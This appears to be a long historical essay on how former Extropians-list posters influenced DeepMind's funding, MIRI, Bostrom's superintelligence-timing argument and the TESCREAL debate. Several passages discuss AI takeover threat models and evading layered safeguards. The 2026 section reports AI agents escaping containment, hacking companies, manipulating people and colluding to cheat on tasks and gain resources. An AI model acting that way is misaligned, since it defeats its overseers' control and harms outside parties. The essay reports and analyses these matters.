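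There are two main accounts of how they met Thiel. One comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind. As *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Millicosm, summarizes it, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

The other comes from Hassabis, who told the New York Times that he had been preparing "for a year" when he went to a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he opened by talking about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and went on to invest about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

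The accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction at the party or shortly before it. Hassabis's version is better evidence about the conversation, because he was there, but only Mallaby's explains how Hassabis came to be invited. Mallaby's version also fits the dates, since the 2010 Summit was in San Francisco on August 14 and 15 and DeepMind was looking for its first investors that year.

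So a former poster to the Extropians list probably did help DeepMind get its first significant investment, but it is harder to say how much difference this made. In a 2017 talk Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and needed convincing that a company could succeed in London. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, Thiel was drawn to DeepMind because almost nobody else believed in its goal, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. A founder who had prepared for a year might have found another way to reach him. But few investors in 2010 would have taken a plan for human-level AI seriously, and the Summit was the obvious place to find one who did.

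The evidence does not support the larger claim that DeepMind grew out of the list. None of its three founders is known to have posted there. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd," though he shared the hope that a single elite team would build superintelligence safely. In 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted a small private team to do this. Mallaby traces Hassabis's idea to the Manhattan Project and to the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*, in which a child prodigy leads a secret team that saves the world.

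SIAI and DeepMind also shared a second backer, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In December 2010, he and Edwin Evans offered to match gifts to SIAI up to $125,000. Tallinn was not among DeepMind's first investors, but his fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million.

### From SIAI to MIRI

SIAI gave up on building its own AI over about a decade, during which its conference helped DeepMind find money to build AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition," a paper about which goals a superintelligent AI should have. He proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He had no method for putting this into code, and doing so came to look harder than building the AI.

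SIAI followed slowly, as the statements of purpose on its tax forms show. In 2007 it replaced its original promise to create a friendly AI with one to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and support a community of researchers. From 2010 it promised to develop only "the theory and particulars" of such a system, and added the broader aim of helping humanity survive future technologies.

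SIAI made one more attempt at building something. In 2008 it helped pay for OpenCog, an open-source AI project based largely on software from Ben Goertzel's company Novamente. A Google program for students paid for eleven interns to work on the project that summer. Goertzel was then SIAI's director of research, but SIAI lost interest in OpenCog, and he gave up the post in 2010.

Academics had begun to notice the safety work by then. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned friendly AI for the first time and cited Yudkowsky.

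Luke Muehlhauser did the most to turn SIAI into a research institute. He arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He belonged to the LessWrong generation and has no known posts to the Extropians list. Timelines credits him with making the organization more professional and improving its reputation with donors and AI researchers.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend giving money to SIAI. He doubted that the organization was well suited to its mission. He also questioned its picture of the problem, because he thought people might build powerful AI as a tool that answers questions, much as a mapping program suggests routes, instead of an agent that pursues its own goals. He had reached this view after a long correspondence with Tallinn in 2011. Dario Amodei, who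 later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had been on their first call. The exchange mattered for SIAI's future because SIAI now had to convince outsiders of its ideas while they were deciding where to send large donations.

The organization then gave up most of its activities other than research. It held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012. The workshops dealt with mathematical questions such as how a program could trust the conclusions of an improved version of itself. In December the organization sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that ran courses on new technology. On January 30, 2013, it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In April Muehlhauser said MIRI would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

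The new name dropped "singularity," a word Yudkowsky had used since his first known message to the Extropians. MIRI's new stated purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact." The statement listed research, public awareness and advice to others first, and then, "as necessary," MIRI building such an intelligence itself.

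## 2015 to 2026: what former participants now do and say about superintelligence

In 2013 MIRI had not ruled out building a superintelligence itself, but by 2025 its leaders wanted to stop anyone from building one. Some other former posters to the Extropians list now think going without superintelligence is the greater danger. The man who started the list chairs a Washington group that campaigns against restrictions on AI.

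On January 9, 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated superintelligence online. "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others, according to Mindplex. "We're not aligned." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI's goals match what people want.

| Former poster | Present work | View and its date | Main reason |
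|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, which he co-founded | Ban superintelligence worldwide (2026) | Nobody knows how to give it safe goals |
| Wei Dai | Independent writer and researcher | Expose the dangers that AI companies overlook (2025) | Fixing only the obvious ones may speed up deployment |
| Nick Bostrom | Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded | Develop it quickly, then pause briefly (2026, counting only people now alive) | Without it, everyone now alive will die anyway |
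| Robin Hanson | Economist at George Mason University | A sudden AI takeover is unlikely (2023) | It would take several rare things at once |
| Max More | Biostasis Technologies, a cryonics organization | Do not pause AI (2026) | Aging is killing everyone, and AI could help |
| Perry Metzger | Runs an AI start-up; chairs Alliance for the Future | Oppose the "panic" about AI (2025) | AI will change the world for the better |

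### MIRI turns to policy

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, took over as MIRI's executive director in 2015 and continued its mathematical research. Its best-known result, from 2016, was a method for a program to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved or disproved. MIRI began a new line of work in 2017 and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it reported that progress had been limited.

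On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity." It was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him as writing that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard." If researchers could not solve it in the time left, the remaining hope was to get more time, which only governments could provide. Since early 2024, MIRI has prioritized policy and public communication over technical research.

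Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the institute's case. Yudkowsky and Soares were among the six authors. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. They will very probably be the wrong goals.
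4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Engineers train a modern AI on huge amounts of data until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into its code, and they can't tell from the result why it behaves that way. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares think this is closer to alchemy than to science. In 2001 Yudkowsky had assumed that programmers would deliberately choose an AI's tendencies, and his plan for "Friendly AI" depended on that. At the January debate he called Friendly AI a failed project because today's systems are "black boxes."

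For the fourth step he still uses the fable of the machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom made it famous, but Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said in the debate that he himself might have thought of it first.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's article of the same name, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques," a condition the title leaves out. A different method might be safe, but they don't think anyone has one.

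They want an international ban on advanced AI, on the computing facilities that could produce it and on research into better algorithms. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, discussed how such an agreement might work, including tracking computer chips and inspecting the places that use them. Yudkowsky told the other debaters that the United States and China should be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that refused to comply. He would count even a conventional war as a success if humanity survived.

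In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as fast as possible, but he now wants people to enhance human intelligence first. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition.

### The debaters' replies

Other speakers in the January debate accepted that today's models are opaque but doubted that a superintelligence would be. They saw language models as tools for building a different kind of AI, which might reason openly, as a scientist does. This is possible, but it is little reassurance if companies reach superintelligence by enlarging their current models. It is also unclear how anyone would check the new AI's design if an opaque system produced it.

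They also preferred several imperfect safeguards to one perfect one. Engineers call this the "Swiss cheese" model because each layer has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. It works well for aircraft and hospitals, where faults occur more or less by chance. A superintelligence trying to get past the safeguards would look for a route through all the holes, so whether the model applies to AI depends on whether people catch dangerous goals in weaker systems first.

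Mindplex's reporter, who admits to being in the "hardline pro-AI camp," also replied that people are black boxes too. We can't inspect one another's minds, yet we mostly live together. But other people share our biology and have roughly the same abilities as we do, and MIRI thinks neither would be true of a superintelligence.

### Dai's hidden problems

Dai is also worried, but less about the obvious dangers. In November 2025 he published an essay on LessWrong, "Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems." A legible problem is one that company leaders and politicians understand, so they are unlikely to release an AI until someone has solved it. An illegible problem is too obscure or difficult for them to recognize, so it doesn't stop them from releasing the AI.

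Dai concluded that some safety research may do harm, because solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay the AI and so leaves less time to deal with the illegible ones. He thought researchers would often do more good by explaining an overlooked problem than by solving a familiar one. For years he has been concerned about one such overlooked problem, whether AIs will be any good at philosophy. An AI that can answer scientific questions but reasons badly about ethics could help people make very large mistakes.

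The argument depends on companies waiting to release an AI until they have fixed the problems they know about. If competition makes them release it anyway, fixing one of those problems makes the AI safer without bringing the release forward.

### Why Oxford closed FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024, after nearly nineteen years. Its staff blamed a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. By their account, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg wrote in his history of FHI that it worked quickly and flexibly, which fitted badly with the university's rigid rules and slow decisions. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy," a phrase Al-Sibai (2025) repeats in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*.

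Oxford acknowledged the institute's contribution to its field but did not publicly answer these complaints in detail, so the only full account comes from people who lost the dispute. A faculty might reasonably want control over an institute whose staff it had to employ and supervise, and Sandberg's description suggests that FHI was hard to administer.

Bostrom's racist 1996 email became public in January 2023, fifteen months before the closure. It can't have started the conflict, because the freeze began in 2020. The email may have made the faculty less willing to settle, but nobody involved is known to have given it as a reason.

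Bostrom left Oxford and is now director of research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to the *Media resources and contact information* page on one of his websites. Macrostrategy is his word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In September 2025 Bostrom said of AI, "It's all happening now." *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), published a few months later, surprised many people who knew him for his warnings. In it he reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for disease and aging.

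Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a heart operation that may kill the patient, who will certainly die of the disease without it. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make, which is to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it then gives people more years on average than never launching it if

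(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The limit depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to one in three. If life afterward were also twice as good, it would rise to two in three.

In a real decision, people could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. A person with 40 years left on average has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year's wait. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk, the wait is worthwhile only when a year of research brings that risk below about 18 percent.

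Bostrom found that an early launch is favored both when safety research is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because waiting gains too little. Fairly slow progress justifies the longest delays, though in most of his cases these are still under ten years. Longer delays make sense if people care less about years in the distant future. He often arrives at a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means quickly reaching the point where a superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

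Yudkowsky could accept most of this arithmetic, because he and Bostrom disagree here about the size of the risk. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which puts the risk above 97 percent. Under Bostrom's model, a superintelligence should never be launched if the risk is extremely high and research isn't reducing it.

They also count different people. Bostrom deliberately considers only those alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and once those generations count, a delay of decades matters little compared with even a small reduction in the risk. Bostrom made that argument in 2003 and cites it in the new paper. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking," but much of the difference comes from the question he chose. In the LessWrong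 discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that he would not defend this standpoint as the correct one, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, classed the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics objected to the use of averages. At a 97 percent risk, the most likely result by far is that everyone dies, and the average looks good only because of a small chance of enormously long lives. The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient agrees to an operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked.

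Sandberg commented on a draft of the paper but may not agree with it. Eric Drexler, who worked with both men at FHI but is not known to have posted to the list, holds a different middle position. In 2019 he argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from many specialized AI services, without creating a single agent with goals of its own. He has developed this view since 2024 in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. It is an appealing way around the third step of MIRI's argument if customers will settle for services, but by 2026 companies were competing to sell agents.

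### Hanson's unlikely combination

Hanson was still arguing with Yudkowsky fifteen years after their debate on Overcoming Bias. He expects AI to transform the economy. In 2023, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, a transition to faster growth is likely sometime in the next few centuries and would take about a decade. The world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might double every few months after that transition.

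He thinks a sudden takeover by one AI is very unlikely because it would require many unusual things to happen together. The advance would have to come in one large jump, improve the AI's abilities broadly, and stay secret inside one project for a long time. Each of these is rare in the history of technology, and all three together are rarer still. The AI would also have to become an agent, and its values would have to change radically as it grew. Its owners would have to miss this change while testing and monitoring a very valuable product.

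This is the doubters' strongest argument, because it draws on how technology has usually developed and doesn't require AI to be weak. If the three conditions were independent and each had a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three being met would be less than 1 percent.

A jump and a broad improvement might well come together, though, because an AI that was good at AI research could improve itself quickly and in many ways. MIRI's argument also doesn't depend on a secret project. If several companies openly build superintelligences whose goals nobody chose, people could lose control to any of them, or to all of them together.

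The best reply to Hanson's last point came in the LessWrong discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. A commenter who had written software for many years said that companies notice the faults that cost them money, such as a broken payment page, and miss many others. An AI planning a takeover would have no reason to reduce its owner's revenue before it succeeded, so it would look like an excellent product.

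Hanson has since written more about what he calls cultural drift. He worries that modern societies are adopting harmful values and no longer face enough competition to correct them, and low birth rates are one of his main examples. He now seems to worry more about this than about AI.

### More and Metzger

In his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, More promises "positive views of the future" and opposes fearmongering. He began a series there on the singularity in June 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and continued it in August with "The Non-Singular Singularity." In the first essay, he argued that economics and other non-technical factors will slow AI's practical effects. A company may need years to reorganize around a new technology even if the technology improves in months. He also doubted that one stage of AI would lead immediately to the next.

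Later that year he argued against two comparisons that supporters of a pause often make. One is with the atomic bomb, whose designers checked beforehand that it would not set the atmosphere on fire, and the other is with the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. According to More's summary, as reproduced in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, both cases involved small, controllable systems and measurable risks, whereas AI is global, diffuse and uncertain.

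He is right that these differences would make a pause harder to design and enforce, but they don't make AI safer. The physicists could go ahead with their test because they had done a calculation, and nobody can do an equivalent one for superintelligence. Yudkowsky could use the same contrast to argue for stopping.

In the January debate, More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of aging and AI might help. Bostrom published his calculation a few weeks later, but More had wanted to abolish aging since the 1980s. More's argument is in tension with his expectation that institutions will slow AI down. If they slow it as much as he expects, its medical benefits will come too late for many people now alive.

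Metzger has gone furthest into politics. According to Alliance for the Future's *About Us*, he chairs the group's board and is the founder and chief executive of an AI start-up that has not yet announced its plans. The Alliance is a non-profit formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI." Guillaume Verdon, another board member, founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. His AI hardware company is called Extropic.

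Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) urged the US government to speed up AI development and argued that "permissionless" development was essential to the country's economy and security. That October the group asked the White House for a single national framework in place of differing state laws. It later joined a coalition that asked Congress to override some state AI laws temporarily, as it explains in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*.

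Metzger may not have written any of these Alliance positions, but as chairman he is responsible for the group's direction. He also has a commercial interest in light regulation. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted his followers to be ready to oppose AI regulation. Metzger's group now opposes it, and Yudkowsky is among those asking for the strictest rules.

### What happened in 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username) reviewed the year since the book's publication in September 2025. It reported that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It also described a similar incident involving Anthropic, in which agents manipulated people.

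One of their targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack. By August it was clear that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access.

These events counted against two of Hanson's points. He had doubted that capable AIs would naturally become agents, but companies turned them into agents because customers wanted agents. He had also expected owners to watch powerful AIs closely. OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, and it did not tell the public until the end of July. The delay doesn't show when OpenAI's staff first noticed the attack, and the agents had not undergone the radical change of values that Hanson had in mind. Still, groups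 of agents had cooperated in ways their owner did not intend.

Hanson was closer to right about secrecy, since no single project seems to have had a long, secret lead. In March, according to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, Anthropic "stumbled upon" a hacking ability in its model Mythos that was comparable to a national government's. The jump was large and unexpected, but Anthropic announced a defensive project in April, and OpenAI had powerful agents of its own within months.

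MIRI had predicted that trained AIs would pursue goals their makers had not chosen, and the agents did. Training that rewards an AI for completing tasks can also reward it for cheating at them. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim that one would kill everyone remains untested. The incidents also gave companies and governments a warning before anything worse had happened. Supporters of layered safeguards hope for such warnings, which are useful only if people act on them.

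More's prediction of slow practical effects is harder to judge after a single year. Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that in 2025 agents were already automating software tasks that took people hours, which is fast for a new technology. But adopting AI requires less reorganization in software than in medicine or manufacturing, where the obstacles More describes should matter most.

### The list today

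The Extropians list's successor, extropy-chat, is still active twenty years after the Extropy Institute closed. On April 23, Clark (2026) sent the list a post titled *Human extinction outlook*. It reported that a researcher quoted in *Nature* had said the graphs showed no sign of AI progress reaching a plateau, but that the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario had moved their date for the singularity from late 2027 to mid-2028 or later.

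John Clark sent the same message to Extropolis, a separate Google group, and to Dai's everything-list. Two weeks later, the web copy on Extropolis had three views, though most members probably read the messages by email. People were still using extropy-chat to argue about when the singularity would come, though one post can't show how busy the list is.

Several people in this history died before 2026. Sasha Chislenko died in 2000, Hal Finney in 2014 and Tim May in 2018. Marvin Minsky, who died in 2016, and Vernor Vinge, who died in March 2024, influenced the list but have no known posts to it. More published a tribute to Vinge in his newsletter that month. FM-2030, who had expected humanity to conquer death by about 2030, died of cancer in July 2000, and Alcor preserved his body.

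## How much of AI risk research can be traced to the list

Several writers trace AI risk research, the rationalist community and cryptocurrency back to the Extropians list. Critics of these movements describe much the same lineage and trace it back further, to eugenics.

### Three versions of the claim

The novelist and journalist Jon Evans made the boldest claim. He began a seven-part series in 2022 with a "teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the 1990s. He called this an "odd seed" that led to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and the birth of Bitcoin. The teenager was Eliezer Yudkowsky. The part about Bitcoin can't be right, because Hal Finney had been on the list for five years before Yudkowsky's first known post, and no known evidence connects Yudkowsky to any early design for digital money.

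Evans, an admirer with reservations, asked in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 7* (2022) whether people should worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) collects the series and adds updates on later events, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok read through the archive in 2023 and claimed only that the list had been influential. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, he wrote that much of today's debate about AI and existential risk had "already been covered in 1996." The archive supports this, since Nick Bostrom, Max More and Anders Sandberg were writing about extinction and the values of superintelligent machines in August 1996. Tabarrok's account of the membership is less reliable, because he counts Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky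 as prominent members and neither has any known posts.

David McFadzean, the list's former administrator, makes the strongest claim for its influence. In *The Future Is Extropian*, he argues that Bitcoin, research on human-level AI, rationalism and prediction markets belong to a single lineage. He credits the way people argued on the list, where they criticized one another directly but in good faith, and a clear argument counted for more than credentials.

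Tom W. Bell, who was there, had a lower opinion of those manners, and some women left because of them. McFadzean also presents his current philosophical project as a continuation of the Extropian tradition, so he has a stake in showing that it was important.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, call this family of movements the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligent life will spread through the universe and transform it. Longtermists think our decisions now should give great weight to their effects on the distant future. In a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that the letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared, and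 called the acronym "not a perfect fix."

Their paper came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, they trace much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century." Judging by the summaries that Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, and Globaia have published, the argument runs as follows:

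1. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
3. From the 1990s, genetic engineering made it possible in theory to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose the improvements and the state does not impose them. They count the Extropians as the first organized transhumanists.
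4. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others carried these ideas into later movements, along with a preoccupation with intelligence and IQ.
5. Those movements, with tens of billions of dollars from wealthy supporters, now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do.

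Some of their evidence comes from the list itself. According to Globaia, they cite messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, as well as members who worried that the media would brand transhumanists as "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." Bostrom has acknowledged writing a racist email that year, but one email can't show how common such views were among some 2,000 posters, and he was then a 23-year-old student and not yet a leader.

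Similar evidence exists outside the list. Goertzel wrote in 2000 that when the critic Mark Dery said he wouldn't compare people at the bottom of society with failed strains of reptile, Hans Moravec replied, "But I would."

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is a more mixed case. Gebru and Torres point out that it lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and so lower the intelligence of the species. But Bostrom also wrote that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic technology would probably overtake any such trend.

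Some prominent people around the list held ugly views about human intelligence, but the evidence doesn't show that AI risk research depends on those views. The worry that people might lose control of a much more capable machine requires comparing machines with people, not groups of people with each other. The connection through Huxley is also weak. To establish it, someone would have to show that More took ideas from Huxley, not just a word.

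Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. They say nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems with well-defined uses.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the critique and argues that the AI safety community's ties to eugenics make it harder to address anti-Blackness in AI. The paper takes its account of those ties from Gebru and Torres, so it is not independent evidence that the ties exist.

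Torres (2026) claims more broadly in *The Media Is Failing Us* that every major AI company in the race to superintelligence "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement. Torres was active in the movement from 2009 to 2019 and knows many of its leading figures. The claim is partly right. Shane Legg of DeepMind went to the Singularity Summit, and Dario Amodei was discussing SIAI's ideas with two effective altruist donors a decade before he co-founded Anthropic. But Google began as a search company and joined this race largely by buying DeepMind. Even a company that came out of the wider movement may have no link to the Extropians list, which was past its peak by the time Torres joined the movement.

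Torres adds that a superintelligence that shared this worldview would probably end the human species. Moravec expected something like it. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes his prediction that "our DNA will find itself out of a job." Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Replies to the critics

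James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in June 2023, before the paper came out. They called the acronym a conspiracy theory that joins quite different philosophies and ignores the progressive wing of each. Hughes, a left-wing sociologist, was an example of that progressive wing, but he had also been secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, which gave him a reason to defend transhumanism. He and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

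Brennan published a longer reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in June 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the term “TESCREAL” is useful for explaining what many people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that AI will shape the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares this to American politics, in which Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things but both believe in elections and free speech.

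Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share such premises as if they also shared all their conclusions. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks most of the dispute about priorities is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within 30 years, not on what they think about future generations.

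Both sides describe the Extropians carelessly. Globaia's digest dates the Extropy Institute to 1988, when only the magazine existed. Brennan defines Extropianism as a belief in settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and treats cosmism as nearly the same thing. That definition leaves out the preference for markets over governments that set More's followers apart from other transhumanists.

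Cosmism is the least familiar name in the acronym, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had "never in my life met a cosmist." It does have a real connection to AI risk research through Ben Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, the year he gave up his post as director of research at SIAI. That connection depends on one man, who soon pursued his work separately.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' own method to them, tracing their language about utopia and apocalypse to early twentieth-century arguments over Christian teachings about the end of the world. Even if this history is right, it wouldn't make Gebru and Torres wrong, just as intellectual roots in eugenics wouldn't make Bostrom wrong about AI.

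### Four kinds of link

Admirers and critics of the list both tend to name someone who posted there and treat the posting as the cause of what that person did later. Whether it was the cause depends on what happened on the list.

- **People met there.** Giulio Prisco recalls in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* that he and More first met through the list in the late 1990s. If two people who met this way go on to found something together, the list probably deserves some credit.
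- **Money came from there.** Subscribers could have paid for a project that no one else would support.
- **An idea first appeared there.** To show this, someone has to check that nobody had published it earlier.
- **The same person belonged to both.** This would be true even if the list had changed nothing. The notes on the authors in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) list Robin Hanson as a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Yudkowsky as a research fellow at MIRI. So both institutes had a former poster, but that alone doesn't mean either one came from the list.

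The table applies these tests to the five cases that writers mention most.

| | People met there | Money came from there | Idea first appeared there | People who belonged to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAI | Brian and Sabine Atkins; probably Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins | Probably some of it | No | All three founders |
| FHI | Bostrom and Sandberg | No; James Martin paid for it | Partly, in Bostrom's 1996 posts | Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson |
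| LessWrong | Probably Yudkowsky and Hanson, who began on the earlier blog | No known case | Partly, in Wei Dai's puzzle about copies | Yudkowsky, Dai, Finney |
| DeepMind | No known case | No; Peter Thiel was the first major investor | No | None of the founders |
| Bitcoin | Unknown, as is its inventor | No known case | No; the closest designs appeared elsewhere | Finney, an early user |

The case for tracing AI risk research to the list is strongest for SIAI. Two of its founders met through the list and married, so the connection goes beyond having used the same list. The list's role in funding SIAI is less certain, because no account records how many of the early donors came from it.

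Ideas that originated on the mailing list are harder to find. Bostrom proposed listing the ways humanity might end, but John Leslie's book already had such a list. Dai's puzzle is a stronger example, though the decision theory he later applied to it was new in 2009, and he had spent much of the intervening time on his own mailing list.

An indirect link is weaker than any of its steps. Crediting the list with DeepMind's early funding, for example, assumes that SIAI would not have existed without the list, that the Singularity Summit would not have existed without SIAI, and that Demis Hassabis would not have found a comparable investor without the Summit. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about one in three.

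### Older and separate sources

The central argument about superintelligence is a generation older than the list. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine." Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and he called this process an "intelligence explosion." The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

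That proviso covers much of the problem AI safety researchers now work on. Yudkowsky's plan for a self-improving "seed AI" came 34 years later.

Gwern's *‘transhumanism’ directory* dates one of Vernor Vinge's pieces on the singularity to 1983. His better-known 1993 essay quotes Good. Vinge also thought that locking up a superintelligent machine would fail, because a mind that ran far faster than its captors would find helpful-sounding advice that would set it free. Yudkowsky acted out much the same argument in two role-playing games in 2002.

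Drexler's Foresight Institute and his warnings about advanced AI were also five years older than the list. Some Extropians belonged to both circles, so an idea that seems to have come from the list may have come from a Foresight meeting.

Effective altruism also began separately from the list. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charities that fight global poverty. MacAskill was nine when the Extropians list opened to the public. The movement later took up AI risk under the influence of former posters, and became one of the main sources of money and recruits for research on it. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, and many effective altruists read Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

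Academic AI researchers had their own reasons to ask about the risks. In 1995, before Yudkowsky's first known post, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell later argued, in *Human Compatible* (2019), that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. By then, however, he knew the work of both Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

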